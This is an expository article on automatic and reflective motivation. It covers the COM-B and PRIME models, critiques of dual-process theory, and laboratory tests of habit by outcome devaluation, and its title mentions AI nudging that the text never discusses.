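# Automatic and reflective motivation in everyday behaviour, and the ethics of AI systems that nudge

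## What automatic and reflective motivation are

Psychologists distinguish *automatic motivation*, which moves people to act without deliberation through habit, impulse or feeling, from *reflective motivation*, which works through conscious evaluation, intention and planning. Suppose a woman decides over dinner to be asleep by eleven because she has an early start, but at midnight she is in bed scrolling through her phone. Her decision and the reasons behind it are reflective motivation. She keeps scrolling mostly because of automatic motivation, which includes the pull of the next video, the habit of reaching for her phone once the light is off, and perhaps some dread of the morning. She may still think she ought to be asleep.

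### The two kinds in the COM-B model

A widely used version of the distinction comes from COM-B, a model that designers of public health programmes use to work out what must change for people to behave differently. In *The behaviour change wheel*, Michie, van Stralen and West (2011) looked for the smallest set of conditions that would account for a behaviour, and they found much the same set in two unrelated sources. One was a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists in the United States, which had settled on skill, a strong intention and the absence of obstacles in the surroundings. The other was criminal law, which traditionally refers to means, opportunity and motive. (Michie and colleagues write that American prosecutors must prove all three, but prosecutors generally do not have to prove motive.) From these sources the researchers took capability, opportunity and motivation, which together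 produce behaviour and give the model its initials.

Both of those lists concern deliberate acts. Michie and colleagues thought this too narrow, and criticised two popular theories of health behaviour for leaving out impulse, habit and emotion. So they defined motivation much more broadly than people usually do, as "all those brain processes that energize and direct behaviour". They divided these into reflective processes, which involve evaluations and plans, and automatic processes, which involve emotions and impulses that come from learned associations or innate dispositions. The woman's decision over dinner is reflective. It is an *intention*, a conscious decision to do something, now or later.

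West and Michie (2021), in *A Brief Introduction to the COM-B Model of Behaviour*, compare capability and opportunity to logic gates. For one person at one moment, if either gate is shut, the behaviour cannot happen, however much the person wants it. If both are open, the behaviour happens when the person is more motivated to do it than anything else available. At midnight, the woman is able to put the phone down, and the room is dark and quiet, but she is also able to scroll, and the phone has charge. What she does therefore depends on which motivation is stronger. This is why West and Michie point out that weakening a rival motivation can work as well as strengthening the desired one. Charging the phone in the kitchen would instead remove the opportunity to scroll in bed.

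The definitions have become more exact over time. In *Why Are There Different Versions of the COM-B Model Diagram?*, West and Michie (2023) describe reflective motivation as involving judgements, intentions or plans, and automatic motivation as involving wants and needs, impulses and opposing impulses. West, Flanagan and Michie (2025) give the most detailed list so far in *A preview of COM-B 2.0*, the slides of a talk given in Wales that November. They divide motivation into nine variables, each of which a researcher could in principle measure across a population.

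| Reflective motivation | Automatic motivation |
|---|---|
| How far people see the behaviour as worthwhile | How habitual or instinctive the behaviour is |
| How confident they are that they can do it | How far people expect it to be enjoyable or satisfying |
| How far they put it ahead of other behaviours | How far they expect it to reduce discomfort |
| How closely it fits their self-identity | How far emotions or urges promote or hamper it |
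| How strongly they intend to do it | |

Any behaviour can be scored on all nine. Going to sleep at eleven would score high in the left-hand column because the woman thinks it worthwhile, intends to do it, and may like to think of herself as someone who keeps sensible hours. Scrolling would score high in the right-hand column and low in the left.

The list is provisional. West and colleagues expected to publish COM-B 2.0 early in 2026. In the podcast episode *Previewing COM-B 2.0* that February, Unlocking Behaviour Change, a company whose directors include West and Michie, called the update "nearly ready to roll" and compatible with the existing model. Three weeks later, according to the company's notes to another episode, *How COM-B can help understand and tackle the intention-action gap*, West wondered whether the changes were big enough to deserve the label 2.0. The final version does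 not seem to have come out by early December 2026, but a detailed list is already in use. Users of the company's *CACTIS Tool*, a website for planning behaviour change programmes, rate 27 separate COM-B factors.

In the 2011 paper, Michie and colleagues hold that all six of the model's components (two kinds each of capability, opportunity and motivation) are necessary for a behaviour except reflective motivation. On this view, a person can act without any plan or judgement, but plans and judgements lead to action only when automatic motivation is also present.

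### How a plan becomes an action, according to PRIME theory

The reason comes from PRIME theory, the account of motivation that West and Michie pair with COM-B. The letters stand for plans, responses, impulses and inhibitions, motives, and evaluations, though not in the order they occur in. West and Michie intend the theory to link narrower theories of choice, emotion and habit, not replace them.

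The sequence starts with a plan. In this theory, a plan forms when someone concludes that they should do something but the conditions for doing it have not yet arrived. The person stores the conclusion in memory, a diary or a list for later. Over dinner, for example, the woman concludes that she should get to sleep early, but it is only seven o'clock. If she had resolved never to use the phone after eleven on any night, West and Michie would call that a personal rule.

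A stored plan can affect what the woman does at eleven only if she remembers it and this revives her belief that she should go to sleep now. That belief is an *evaluation*, a judgement that something is good or bad, right or wrong, useful or harmful. West and Michie distinguish a belief that is active at this moment from a standing tendency to hold it, and only the active belief can affect what she does. If she is absorbed in a video and never notices the time, her high opinion of sleep has no influence. If she does notice, she may change her evaluation and decide that ten more minutes will not hurt. People tend to believe what they want to believe, and they often make an exception when a value conflicts with something they want.

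Suppose she remembers, and still thinks she should sleep. To act on that belief, she also has to feel what West and Michie call a *motive*. This can be a want, which is an attraction that comes from anticipating pleasure or satisfaction, or a need, which is an attraction that comes from anticipating relief from discomfort. If her eyes are sore, or if the thought of waking up rested appeals to her, the belief that she should sleep has produced a motive. If the belief leaves her indifferent, she goes on scrolling even though she knows she shouldn't.

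A motive produces an *impulse*, a pattern of brain activity that starts and coordinates a movement. Inhibitions are patterns that oppose it. Impulses and inhibitions compete, and the outcome is the *response*, in this case whether she puts the phone on the bedside table.

A plan therefore affects action only if the person remembers it at the right time, still believes in it, and still wants or needs to carry it out. At each point, something else may determine what they do. West and Michie consider this an important reason why so many intentions are never carried out. Scrolling can happen without these steps, because a *cue*, meaning a place, time, event or feeling that sets off a learned response, can trigger an impulse directly, without a plan, an evaluation or a want. For example, the end of one video and the appearance of the next can set the thumb moving.

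Hofmann, Friese and Wiers describe this short route in more detail in *Impulsive versus reflective influences on health behavior* (2008), using the example of potato crisps. Someone who eats crisps often enough comes to associate the idea of crisps with the pleasure of eating them and the movement of hand to mouth. Later, seeing a bag when somewhat hungry reactivates these associations and produces an impulse, which includes both an attraction to the crisps and a readiness to reach for them. They use "impulse" to mean a response that arises when a general state such as hunger meets a particular object, whereas impulsivity is a lasting character trait. Impulses take no effort, so they arise whether or not the person has attention to spare, and they don't depend on the person agreeing with the association. The paper opens with a writer's comic account of planning to eat one crisp every three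 minutes so that the bag would last a whole film, then finishing it during the previews. He had a clear rule and remembered it, but every handful brought a new impulse that competed with it.

In PRIME theory, automatic and reflective motivation are less opposed than they first appear. West and Michie class wants, needs and impulses as automatic, and the woman's plan to sleep can move her muscles only by producing a want or need and then an impulse. Even a fully deliberate act therefore depends on automatic motivation in its final steps. This fits the 2011 remark that reflective motivation is the one component a behaviour can do without.

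West and Michie's fundamental principle that people always pursue what they most want or need at that moment deserves some suspicion. Read literally, it is hard to reconcile with the short route, because an impulse that comes straight from a cue has no want behind it. The principle also seems untestable if the only evidence of someone's strongest want is that they acted on it. It is more useful as practical advice, because it suggests that anyone hoping to change what the woman does at midnight should pay more attention to what she will feel then than to what she thought over dinner.

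### Charged and cold motivation

COM-B's definition of motivation includes every brain process that drives behaviour. Williams (2023), in *A meta-theoretical framework for organizing and integrating theory and research on motivation*, starts from the narrower definition that motivation is "a wanting or desire to do something". Williams, a health psychologist, wanted to connect two literatures that rarely met. One well-known theory of addiction explains smoking by withdrawal and craving, while the theory of planned behaviour explains giving up smoking by intentions and the beliefs behind them. Neither theory has a role for the other's explanation, although a smoker who is trying to quit has both cravings and intentions.

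Williams distinguishes the two kinds by how they feel and where they come from. Automatic motivation is *affectively charged*, or full of feeling. It is a desire to do something that has brought immediate pleasure or relief in the past, or a dread of doing something that has brought immediate displeasure. Reflective motivation is *affectively cold* and comes from consciously and deliberately considering what the behaviour will lead to. The woman's pull towards the next video is automatic, while her intention to sleep, which she formed by thinking about the next day, is reflective. Dread can also conflict with an intention, as when a person intends to exercise for their health but feels their heart sink as the workout approaches.

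The framework borrows from *dual-process theories*, which divide mental processes into a fast, automatic type and a slow, deliberate type, often called System 1 and System 2. On this view, people are unaware of automatic processing until it produces a result. Williams compares it to reading "5 + 3" and thinking of 8 whether one wants to or not. Critics doubt that mental processes divide so neatly, and Williams does not claim that automatic and reflective motivation are natural kinds, meaning categories that exist whether or not psychologists find them useful.

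A second way to tell the two apart is whether it makes sense to ask for reasons. It is odd to ask someone who likes cake why they want the chocolate cake, because the wanting has causes but the person has no reasons to report. If they have just turned the cake down, it makes sense to ask why, because they usually have an answer, such as a diet. Similarly, the woman could explain at once why she wanted to be asleep by eleven, but she might just shrug if asked why she wants the next video.

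Williams also holds that only reflective motivations can be *second-order*, that is, directed at one's own motivations. People say "I wish I did not want to drink so much", or that they want to want to exercise. The woman may wish she did not feel drawn to the phone. Williams's framework allows no automatic counterpart to such a wish. This follows partly from defining automatic motivation as desire or dread attached to a behaviour, since a wish about one's desires is attached to something else. Some cases fit awkwardly, such as a smoker's sudden disgust at their own craving, which is a quick, emotional reaction to a desire. The underlying idea is still sensible, because a person normally has to notice a desire and take some view of it to want it gone, while wanting to watch the next video requires neither.

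The two sets of definitions treat habit differently. In COM-B, habit is a central case of automatic motivation. Yet many habits involve hardly any feeling. The woman may open an app without craving or enjoying it, and almost without noticing. Because this is neither affectively charged nor deliberate, it doesn't clearly fit Williams's definitions, but it easily fits COM-B's. Not all researchers count habit as motivation. *A prospective study exploring the construct and predictive validity* of COM-B for physical activity, a survey of 186 healthy adults, used habit as the main indicator of capability. For everyday behaviour, much of which is routine, the broader COM-B sense of "automatic" is more useful, and Williams's account describes well the part of it that people feel.

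### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Self-determination theory, the work of the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Roughly, people are intrinsically motivated when they do something for its own sake and extrinsically motivated when they do it for what it brings. Williams's view in 2023 is that this distinction does not clearly map onto the one between automatic and reflective motivation, although an earlier framework that Williams helped to develop listed intrinsic motivation alongside craving and dread, which are automatic. The woman's motivation could combine the two distinctions in all four ways. She may scroll because the videos amuse her, which is automatic and intrinsic. She may check her messages in a flash of worry about her boss, which is automatic and extrinsic. Going to bed for the sake of tomorrow's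 meeting is reflective and extrinsic. If she thinks over how to spend a free evening and chooses a novel simply because reading is worth doing, her motivation is reflective and intrinsic.

Automatic motivation can be conscious. People feel cravings vividly, even though the process that produces them happens outside awareness. Williams gives the example of someone who smells fresh cookies and wants one. The person is aware of the desire but did not choose it. Pain from a stubbed toe is also conscious and unchosen. Reflective motivation, meanwhile, is out of mind most of the time. Between dinner and eleven o'clock, the woman's plan was a stored disposition that she was not thinking about, which by West and Michie's account is a large part of its weakness.

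Both automatic and reflective motivation can serve good or bad ends. A habit of plugging in the phone in the hall at half past ten would get the woman to sleep more reliably than her resolution did, and someone can deliberate carefully to plan a fraud. Examples in this field can obscure this because they tend to set a wise plan against a foolish urge. Williams's explanation is that researchers who study craving and desire mostly study temptations, while those who study intentions mostly study self-control. Often the two kinds of motivation don't conflict. Someone who smells the cookies and has no wish to avoid sweets will both want one and intend to get one.

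### The case of expected enjoyment

Expected enjoyment is a hard case for the definitions because the two frameworks seem to classify it differently. West and colleagues list it in COM-B 2.0 as a variable of automatic motivation. For Williams, an expectation of pleasure that a person consciously considers is one of the sources of *reflective* motivation, like an expectation of better health. Williams says that automatic desires do not come from such expectations; for example, a person can want cake without first telling themselves that it will taste good.

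Each position is consistent with its own assumptions. PRIME theory defines a want as an attraction that arises from anticipated pleasure. COM-B classes wants as automatic, so expected enjoyment counts as automatic too. Williams classifies motivations by the process that produces them, and weighing up future pleasures is a deliberate process even when the pleasures are trivial.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "expect", which covers two different states. Suppose that at eleven the woman thinks it over and decides to watch the next episode of a series, because she is not sleepy, the episode will probably be good, and she would enjoy it more than lying awake. She has made a judgement about a consequence, and it would be strange to call that automatic. Now suppose that the episode starts to load and she feels drawn to it. She anticipates something here too, but makes no judgement.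 PRIME theory classes the judgement that something would be enjoyable as an evaluation and the felt attraction as a want, whereas the COM-B 2.0 variable, as worded in the preview, merges them.

The wording matters when researchers try to measure the variable. Asking people how much they expect to enjoy a behaviour makes them stop and form a judgement, so their answers may depend more on reflective motivation than on the pull they feel when the moment comes. People may also infer from having wanted the cake that they must have expected to like it. Recent studies that apply COM-B to interviews suggest how the coding could go wrong. *Exploring Factors Related to Self-Advocacy Among Patients Receiving Maintenance Hemodialysis in China* (2026) places beliefs about the value and consequences of a behaviour under reflective motivation. *Health Behaviour Change in Weight Management for People With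 Higher Weight* (2026) also places beliefs about consequences there, and reserves automatic motivation for emotional associations and reinforcement. "I think I'd enjoy it" is a belief about a consequence, so it counts as reflective under that scheme but as automatic under the COM-B 2.0 preview.

Williams's answer seems better for deliberate expectations, and West and colleagues' for felt ones. In practice, we can tell which kind is motivating someone by seeing what happens when the expectation changes. Suppose the woman recalls that the last few episodes were dull and concludes that she would not enjoy this one. If she loses interest, her interest depended on judging that she would enjoy it. If she still feels drawn to the episode and watches anyway, something other than that judgement was motivating her.

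## Whether mental processes divide into two kinds

The distinction between automatic and reflective motivation draws on dual-process theories, so a fault in those theories may also affect the distinction. The main objection to these theories is that "automatic" covers several different properties, and a process can have some of them without the others.

### Four features of automatic processes

In *The four horsemen of automaticity*, Bargh (1994) separated four features that psychologists had tended to treat as one. *Awareness* is whether the person is conscious of the process, *intention* is whether they meant to start it, *efficiency* is how little attention it needs, and *controllability* is whether they can stop or change it.

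In the strongest form of dual-process theory, every deliberate process is conscious, intentional, demanding and controllable, and every automatic process is unconscious, unintentional, efficient and uncontrollable. Four yes-or-no features can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, so the theory predicts that 14 combinations never occur.

Wegner and Bargh, in a 1998 chapter for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, explain how psychologists came to claim that mental processes divide into two opposite kinds. Researchers broadly agreed on what conscious processing was like, but two groups had studied different alternatives to it. One group studied skills such as typing, which people start on purpose and then carry out with little attention. The other studied what the mind does with information before the person is aware of it. When psychologists built the first models contrasting automatic and conscious processes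 in the 1970s, they merged the findings of both groups by defining automatic processes as the opposite of conscious ones in every respect.

One of the best-known experiments from that period does not fit the definition. Shiffrin and Schneider (1977) asked people to search for a target, such as the letter G, among other items on a rapidly changing display. At first, each extra item slowed them down. After long practice with targets that never appeared as distractors, extra items no longer slowed them down. The search had become efficient, but people were still searching on purpose.

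Driving is a more familiar example. An experienced driver intends to drive and can pull over at any time, yet handles the pedals with attention to spare. The other features don't always occur together either. Darley and Latané (1968) found that people were less likely to help in an emergency when others were present. The participants knew that others were there but said this had not affected them, so they were aware of the situation but not of its influence. In a 1977 experiment by Neely, a word set off an automatic response that participants knew to be wrong. They did not intend the response, but could suppress it if they had enough time. Worry is also unintended, but it can take up nearly all of a person's attention.

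The woman who scrolls through her phone at midnight is another mixed case. She knows she is scrolling and can stop once she remembers her plan, but she never decided to carry on, and scrolling takes her very little effort.

### The argument for abandoning the two types

In *Two is not always better than one* (2009), the psychologists Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul questioned whether the paired features were as well correlated as a theory of two systems requires. They also thought the theories were vague and the evidence for them weak. Keren later added that if a feature comes in degrees, nobody can say where one system ends and the other begins (quoted in Nadurak, *Dual-Process Theory as a Theory of the Classification of Information Processing Acts*, 2021).

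Melnikoff and Bargh took this further in *The Mythical Number Two* (2018). They restated their argument in a letter later that year, *The Insidious Number Two*, and it runs as follows:

1. Nobody has ever shown that the four features correlate with one another.
2. There are good reasons to assume that they do not correlate at all.
3. The features are themselves incoherent.
4. Psychologists should therefore abandon the division into two types.

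The University of Cambridge's *Two Systems? and Summer Shut-Down* reproduces their analogy with cars. A car can be a convertible or a hard-top, manual or automatic, petrol or electric, foreign or domestic. These differences are real, but nobody concludes that there are only two types of car, one of which is always a foreign, manual, petrol convertible.

The lack of evidence that the features correlate is a serious problem for the strong theory, but the claim that they do not correlate at all is much harder to support. A single case like driving shows that the features do not always go together, but not how often they do. Finding out would require a representative sample of mental processes, and it is hard to see how to draw one, or even how to count the processes.

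A well-known puzzle illustrates the charge of incoherence. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, people tend to think of 10 cents first, although the answer is 5 cents. Melnikoff and Bargh point out that "10 cents" comes to mind uncontrollably, but only because the person is intentionally trying to solve the problem, so it is unclear whether the process as a whole is intentional. The same difficulty arises for awareness. Moors (2016) notes in *Automaticity* that someone can be conscious of what sets a process off, of its result, or of the step from one to the other.

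Nadurak suggests classifying single acts of combining two pieces of information instead of whole processes. Setting out to solve the puzzle and thinking of "10 cents" would then be separate acts, and each could belong to one type. This largely answers the objection, but almost any everyday behaviour includes acts of both types, so we could no longer call the behaviour as a whole automatic or deliberate.

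### Defining features and correlates

Evans and Stanovich, two leading dual-process theorists, had already given up the strong claim five years before Melnikoff and Bargh's article. Their paper *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) distinguishes the features that define each type of process from those that merely tend to accompany it. They prefer the terms Type 1 and Type 2 because "System 1" wrongly suggests that a single brain system carries out all automatic processing.

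For Evans and Stanovich, a Type 1 process is *autonomous*, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It does not need working memory, the limited store in which people hold and manipulate information. A Type 2 process does need working memory, and it also involves *cognitive decoupling*, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes, as when the woman imagines getting through tomorrow on five hours' sleep. Speed and consciousness only correlate with the distinction, so a fast Type 2 process would not refute the theory. Either type can produce good or bad answers. Type 1 processes do well where practice has taught people which cues to rely on, and badly where someone else arranges the cues for their own profit, as in advertising or supermarket layouts.

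Evans and Stanovich consider the demand for perfect alignment a straw man, because no theory in psychology could meet it. They answer the worry about degrees by arguing that differences in how carefully people reason are variation within Type 2 processing and do not blur the line between the types.

The most persuasive evidence for two kinds of process comes from experiments that interfere with one kind but not the other. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from their premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. This does not follow, but 71% of people accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. Later experiments made people answer quickly or memorise something at the same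 time. People then relied more on what they already believed and less on logic, rather than answering at random, as we would expect if logic needs working memory and belief does not. This result supports a distinction in efficiency, but it does not show that the influence of belief was also unconscious or impossible to control.

Evans, Stanovich and three other theorists then replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018). They objected that the critics were attacking a claim that current theorists had explicitly rejected. They argued that a dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides processes in two, and that other features need not follow the same division.

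Melnikoff and Bargh answered that hardly anyone else in the field agreed, and that the five still made the assumption in their own work. In 2015, for instance, Pennycook had described Type 1 processes as "intuitive, fast, autonomous, and high capacity". Melnikoff and Bargh also argued that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else cannot yield predictions.

Pennycook and colleagues are right that a dual-process theory can survive even if the features don't always occur together. Such a theory still makes predictions, since the experiments on logic and belief directly test whether a response needs working memory. But this weaker theory is much less useful. If all we know about the woman's scrolling is that it is autonomous, we cannot infer that she is unaware of it or unable to stop. Many people who use the labels "System 1" and "System 2" make that kind of inference. Evans and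 Stanovich still expect the features to be strongly correlated, but Melnikoff and Bargh are right that nobody has measured this.

Theorists also disagree about which feature should define the two types. Nadurak reports the objection that even intuitive answers need a little working memory, which would make the difference one of degree. Evans has since added a feeling of rightness to the definition of Type 1, because autonomy alone would include processes such as visual perception. Nadurak prefers conscious control. Dewey proposes the moment when the mind first commits extra resources to a problem, and argues that this is an all-or-nothing event. With so many candidates, it is too early to treat any of them as the real boundary.

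### Whether some answers require deliberation

De Neys, a co-author of the 2018 reply, has since challenged a different part of the theory. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), he rejects the assumption, which he calls *exclusivity*, that only deliberation can produce certain responses.

Suppose you win a prize for drawing a red marble. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. The small tray gives you a better chance of winning, 10% against 9%, but people often choose the large one because it has more red marbles. On the usual account, people compare the numbers of red marbles intuitively but can compare the proportions only by deliberating.

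To test this, researchers ask people to answer each problem twice. They must give the first answer immediately, often while memorising something, and can take as long as they like over the second. Most people who end up with the right answer gave it the first time, whereas exclusivity predicts that they would usually have started with the wrong one. Deliberation helps, but less than the theory implies. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that restricting deliberation on a wide range of reasoning problems reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%. Even people who get such problems wrong tend to be slower and less confident than they are on similar problems where intuition and logic agree, which suggests that they have some sense of the correct answer.

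These experiments cannot rule out exclusivity. As De Neys acknowledges, no theory specifies how many seconds of thought count as deliberation, so a defender can always say that people deliberated very quickly. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, agrees that exclusivity is doubtful but argues that pitting two processes against each other reveals little about what either could do alone. Some evidence for two processes does not depend on speed. *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) accepts De Neys's point about dilemmas in which killing one person would save several, but cites studies of patients with brain damage as strong evidence that separate emotional and rational processes produce the conflicting responses.

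De Neys's second objection is that dual-process theorists cannot explain how people know when to start deliberating. They commonly propose that deliberation monitors intuition and steps in when the two disagree. But deliberation could detect that "the large tray" conflicts with the proportions only if it had already worked them out. A quick, low-effort check does not solve the problem, because if it can find the right answer, the more demanding kind of deliberation is unnecessary, and if it cannot, it has nothing to compare the intuition with. Adding a third system to compare the two answers also fails, because deliberation must still produce its answer first.

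Other theorists suppose that intuition and deliberation both run all the time. This removes the need for a mechanism to switch between them, but people would waste effort on easy problems and have to wait for deliberation before they could trust their intuition. A more coherent view would be that people with an intuitive answer start deliberating only when something outside prompts them. However, this does not explain how some people correct themselves without prompting.

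De Neys solves this by dropping exclusivity. If intuition can produce both answers, a person may feel torn between them before deliberation begins, and this uncertainty can trigger it. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, conclude more radically that the paradox arises only because theorists assume two systems. They point to a model in which people learn from experience how much effort is worthwhile in a given situation. Someone who has lost money on hunches about odds, for example, might think for longer next time. This model avoids the paradox but still distinguishes between more and less effortful thinking, a difference hardly anyone in the debate denies.

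### What "automatic" can still mean

The evidence allows a weaker distinction than the one in popular accounts of System 1 and System 2. A process can be more or less efficient, intended or unintended, conscious or unconscious, and easy or hard to stop. Some of these features may often occur together, but we cannot infer one from another. Sherman and Klein (2023) conclude that researchers have to test which features a given process has.

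The answer may also depend on the circumstances. Moors treats the features as conditions under which a process can occur rather than as fixed properties of the process, and reviews evidence that one condition can make up for another. For example, a person absorbed in a video may miss a quiet alarm but notice a loud one, because the louder sound makes up for the lack of attention.

Moors therefore advises anyone who calls a process automatic to say which feature they mean. COM-B's definition of automatic motivation leaves open whether people are aware of it or could resist it, yet such features affect what would help in practice. If the woman scrolls without noticing how late it is, a clock on the screen might be enough. If she knows the time but is no longer thinking about her plan, a reminder would help more. If scrolling takes so little effort that she can keep it up when exhausted, waiting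 until she is tired will not help. If she cannot stop once she has started, the phone has to be out of reach before she gets into bed.

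## What a habit is and how researchers test for one

Researchers usually test for habit by checking whether an action still depends on its consequences. If a person keeps doing something after its reward has become worthless to them, the researchers infer that a cue is triggering the action. Rats often show habits on this test after long training, but people seldom do in the laboratory, and psychologists disagree about why.

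### How repetition links a cue to a response

Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used to change real-world behaviour?*, define habit as a process in which a cue automatically triggers an impulse to act, because the person has repeatedly acted that way when the cue was present. Suppose the woman who scrolls at midnight first took her phone to bed to check the time of a meeting. She switched off the light, picked up the phone and found something that interested her. On later nights she did the same, and usually found something interesting again. Each repetition strengthened the association, until switching off the light could trigger the impulse to reach for the phone even when she had nothing to check.

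On most nights she may feel almost nothing as she reaches for it. But if she tries to resist, Gardner and colleagues expect her to feel a growing urge.

For a habit to form, the setting has to stay much the same, because someone who picks up the phone at random moments never pairs the movement with a particular cue. Habits also form slowly. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) cites a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. Once a cue and a behaviour are associated, the association can remain after the behaviour stops. Some drivers quickly went back to driving after temporary road closures, and people who have changed their diet still report struggling in familiar places months later. Researchers disagree about whether an unused association fades. Gardner and colleagues suggest that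 it weakens but never quite disappears.

A habit can start an action or carry it through. In *habitual instigation*, a cue prompts someone to start an action without deciding to, such as heading for the shower after waking up. In *habitual execution*, the person carries out the steps automatically once the action has begun, and each finished step cues the next. Either can occur without the other. For example, someone can decide to take a shower and then wash automatically. The woman's reach for the phone is habitual instigation, and her flicking from one video to the next is habitual execution. Breaking the first habit would reduce how often she picks up the phone, while breaking the second might shorten each session.

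### Frequent behaviour, routine, craving and addiction

People can do something often without having a habit. A nurse may check the dose on a chart thousands of times, each time because the dose matters. Gardner and colleagues warn against treating a long-lasting behaviour as evidence of habit, since people also keep up behaviours they enjoy or are glad to have adopted. A routine is a regular sequence of actions. It may contain many habits, but a pilot who works through a written checklist follows a routine that depends on reading each line.

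Craving differs from habit because it is a felt desire for something. If crisps began to make a person sick, that person would probably stop craving and eating them, but a purely habitual eater might still reach into the bag. Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if it depends on what the person expects it to bring and how much they want that. Eating crisps out of craving is therefore goal-directed, even though COM-B classes the craving as automatic motivation. Tests for habit identify only the part of automatic motivation that no longer depends on wanting the result, so they do not separate automatic from reflective motivation as a whole.

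Some researchers explain addiction as habit that has grown too strong, and several studies have found that people with addictions change their behaviour less than others do when a reward loses its value. But people can also pursue a drug because they want it. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hogarth and Chase, who tried to make tobacco less attractive to smokers by satiating them with it. The smokers kept responding for cigarettes at a high rate. They knew they would want to smoke again later, so their persistence was at least partly sensible planning.

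### Outcome devaluation in rats

The standard test for habit is *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats in the early 1980s. It has four steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researcher makes the pellets worthless to the rat. One method is to let the rat eat its fill. Another is to give it pellets and then lithium chloride, which causes nausea.
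3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.
4. The researcher compares how often the rat presses with how often rats press for food that has kept its value.

In the third step, pressing the lever must deliver no pellets, because a rat that received the nauseating pellets could learn afresh not to press. Without them, the rat can adjust only by combining what it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. The review *Investigating habits* (2014) describes an early experiment by Adams in which rats with modest training pressed less after devaluation. With extensive training, rats keep pressing, and researchers call the pressing a habit.

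However, a rat might also keep pressing because it is confused or because something has impaired its ability to use what it knows. In *Stimulus control of habits*, Turner and Balleine (2023) therefore looked for more direct evidence that a cue controlled the pressing. They gave 20 rats two levers. Both levers delivered the same sugar pellets, but each worked only while its own combination of light and sound was on. Over three days, half of the rats received lithium chloride after eating pellets, and the other half harmless salt water.

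When the levers delivered no pellets, the two groups pressed at similar rates. Both mostly chose the lever that matched the signal, so they were not confused about what to press. When the pellets came back, the previously ill rats pressed less and ate fewer of them. They did dislike the pellets, but their dislike had not affected their pressing until the pellets reappeared.

In a second experiment, Turner and Balleine made one of the signals unreliable, so that pressing was rewarded only half the times it came on. Under that signal, the rats became sensitive to devaluation again, which fits the view that habits need a stable setting. But long training does not always produce a habit, even in rats. Colwill and Rescorla found in 1985 that rats still took the value of the reward into account after extensive training, and later work suggests that having a choice of responses can keep an action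 goal-directed.

### Whether longer training makes people insensitive to devaluation

For several years, only one published experiment showed the same effect of training in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, recruited 32 people who liked chocolate and corn chips and asked them to fast for at least six hours. Participants lay in a brain scanner and saw abstract images, each indicating which button to press. They could press as often as they liked. Each second there was a one in ten chance that a reward would become available, and the next press then earned an M&M or a corn chip to eat afterwards.

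Half of the participants trained for 16 minutes on one day, while the others trained for six times as long over three days. Each person then ate one of the two foods until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the scanner for a three-minute test without rewards. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten, but the three-day group pressed for it about as much as before, even though they also rated it much less pleasant. This matched the pattern Adams had found in rats, although each group had only about 15 people.

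De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through longer training, and failed each time. In three of the experiments, people avoided electric shocks, avoided loud noises or earned points. The other two copied the snack experiment closely, with 64 participants in one and 51 in the other. In the 51-person experiment, the three-day group pressed the buttons about 11,400 times on average, compared with 2,100 in the one-day group. Both groups cut back by similar amounts on the food they had eaten.

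People in the three-day group, who trained for longer, agreed more strongly that they had "pressed without having to consciously remember to", although their overall automaticity score was not significantly higher. An action can apparently take less thought and still depend on its consequences.

Pool and colleagues repeated the snack experiment in several laboratories, and a team led by Rani Gera repeated it in a scanner, in case the stress of scanning had helped to produce the original result. Neither team found that longer training made people less sensitive to devaluation. But when they looked at individuals, most people in both the one-day and three-day groups had hardly changed their behaviour after devaluation. A minority who did change accounted for the difference in the averages. Both teams concluded that one day of the task was enough to create habits, so two more days added little.

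Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these people still wanted the food. Someone who has eaten a bowl of M&Ms knows they won't have to eat the ones they earn in the test and may want some later. Others may have stopped eating before they were full, because they were embarrassed or wanted to finish the experiment. If so, pressing for more was goal-directed, and the devaluation had failed.

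To check this, the researchers replaced the food with money. They trained 107 students for either one day or three, and the students earned cash whenever a diamond or a gold bar appeared. A message then told them that one of the two, such as gold, would now reduce their earnings. The length of training again had no significant effect on how much the students cut back on the reward that now cost them money.

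When the researchers sorted participants by how much they had adjusted, 71 fell into a clearly sensitive group and 36 into a less sensitive one. The less sensitive group contained 24 of the 55 people with one day of training but only 12 of the 52 with three days. We would expect the opposite if practice had made people more habitual. Even the less sensitive group generally adjusted to some extent. A few of its members never pressed for the devalued reward during the test, but they had pressed so little during training that their calculated drop was tiny.

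The apparent habits were most common among people for whom devaluation had worked least well. People in the less sensitive group rated the devalued reward as less unpleasant than the others did. The smaller the gap between someone's ratings of the two rewards, the less they tended to adjust, with a correlation of 0.32. In the data from Pool's and Gera's experiments, the researchers found similar correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28, between the change in how pleasant people found the foods and the change in how much they pressed.

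Pool's and Gera's explanation has some support. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, cite evidence that a simple laboratory habit can form within a day with around 1,000 repetitions, and the one-day group in de Wit's first snack experiment pressed about 1,900 times. But a habit should be stronger after three days than after one, and a good test should detect the difference. The idea that one day already produces the strongest possible habit also fits badly with the finding that people who trained for longer were more sensitive to a change in the reward.

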